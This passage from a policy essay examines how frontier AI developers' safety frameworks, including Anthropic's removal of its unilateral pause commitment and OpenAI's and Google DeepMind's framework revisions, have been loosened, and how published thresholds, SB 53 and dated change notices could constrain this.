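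These thresholds don't go out of date when training gets cheaper, because a small model that can help make a weapon crosses the line just as a large one does. But it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed it. In May 2025 Anthropic took the cautious course and applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model was over the threshold for weapons. About a week earlier, though, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard so that the company no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that process a model's weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, complained that it had done so quietly.

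The other two frameworks changed as well. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly and judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In its February 2025 version, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. But it tightened its framework that September by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation.

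The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause. In the original policy, Anthropic had promised to stop training more powerful models if safeguards fell behind. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits Anthropic to regular public reports on risk.

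Anthropic argued that tests were too imprecise to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were weak evidence for persuading others to act. It added that governments had been slower to regulate than it had hoped, and that the strongest security measures might be beyond any one company. It also argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

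Critics objected that the promise was withdrawn as it became likely to matter. Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models, told TIME that without clear thresholds danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm, though he welcomed the emphasis on public reporting. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision, The Next Web reported.

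Anthropic's strongest point is the one about measurement, because its experience with Claude Opus 4 supports it. The point about competitors is a weaker reason for changing the policy, since Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. They may be closer now, but a commitment to pause was always going to be tested when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. However, nobody has shown that a pause by one company would have slowed the rest.

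*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, says that all three developers have "walked back or worked around" their commitments and that no outside standard prevented it. Wilson set the missile limit and the Army was bound by it, but a developer that writes its own threshold, runs the tests and can amend the text can change the limit without lobbying anyone.

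State law now limits this a little. Under SB 53, a large developer can still weaken its framework, but if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) calls for more disclosure in Europe, where providers' own criteria still partly define what "frontier" and "safe" mean. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind a safety claim, such as what counted as a conclusive test and when the developer stopped testing. This would let outsiders see those choices without restricting what providers choose.

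### What flexibility costs

Most of the pressure on flexible rules is to loosen them. France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to help their companies, and opposition to SB 53 led to a higher revenue test and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust it. Computer makers and Nvidia also pushed for looser export limits. These changes may still have been right, and the EU's own technical advisers also favoured a higher number. But a regulator that waits for complaints before revising a threshold will hear mainly from companies that want looser rules. It could correct for this by deciding in advance what evidence would lower the threshold, such as a small model passing a test for dangerous biological knowledge.

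Uncertainty is a more ordinary problem, and an easier one to reduce. A training run typically takes two to six months. A developer might start a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March under a threshold of 10²⁶, then learn in June that the threshold has fallen to 10²⁵ and the run now needs a full risk assessment. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall, wait a minimum time between changes, and keep a separate emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs. The law could also apply each change only to runs that start after the announcement, although some developers would then hurry to start before it.

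The uncertainty is far worse when no threshold is published. ARI (2026) claims that the Trump administration is regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If so, the government can respond immediately to a new danger, but companies can't tell what would satisfy the government, and outsiders can't tell whether it treats competitors alike.

Quiet weakening of a threshold has the simplest remedy. Whoever changes a threshold or grants a waiver can publish a dated notice with the old number, the new number and the reason, and can give each waiver an expiry date. In January 1958, a one-page notice from the Defense Department could have recorded whether Pershing was an exception to the 200-mile limit or whether the limit no longer applied.
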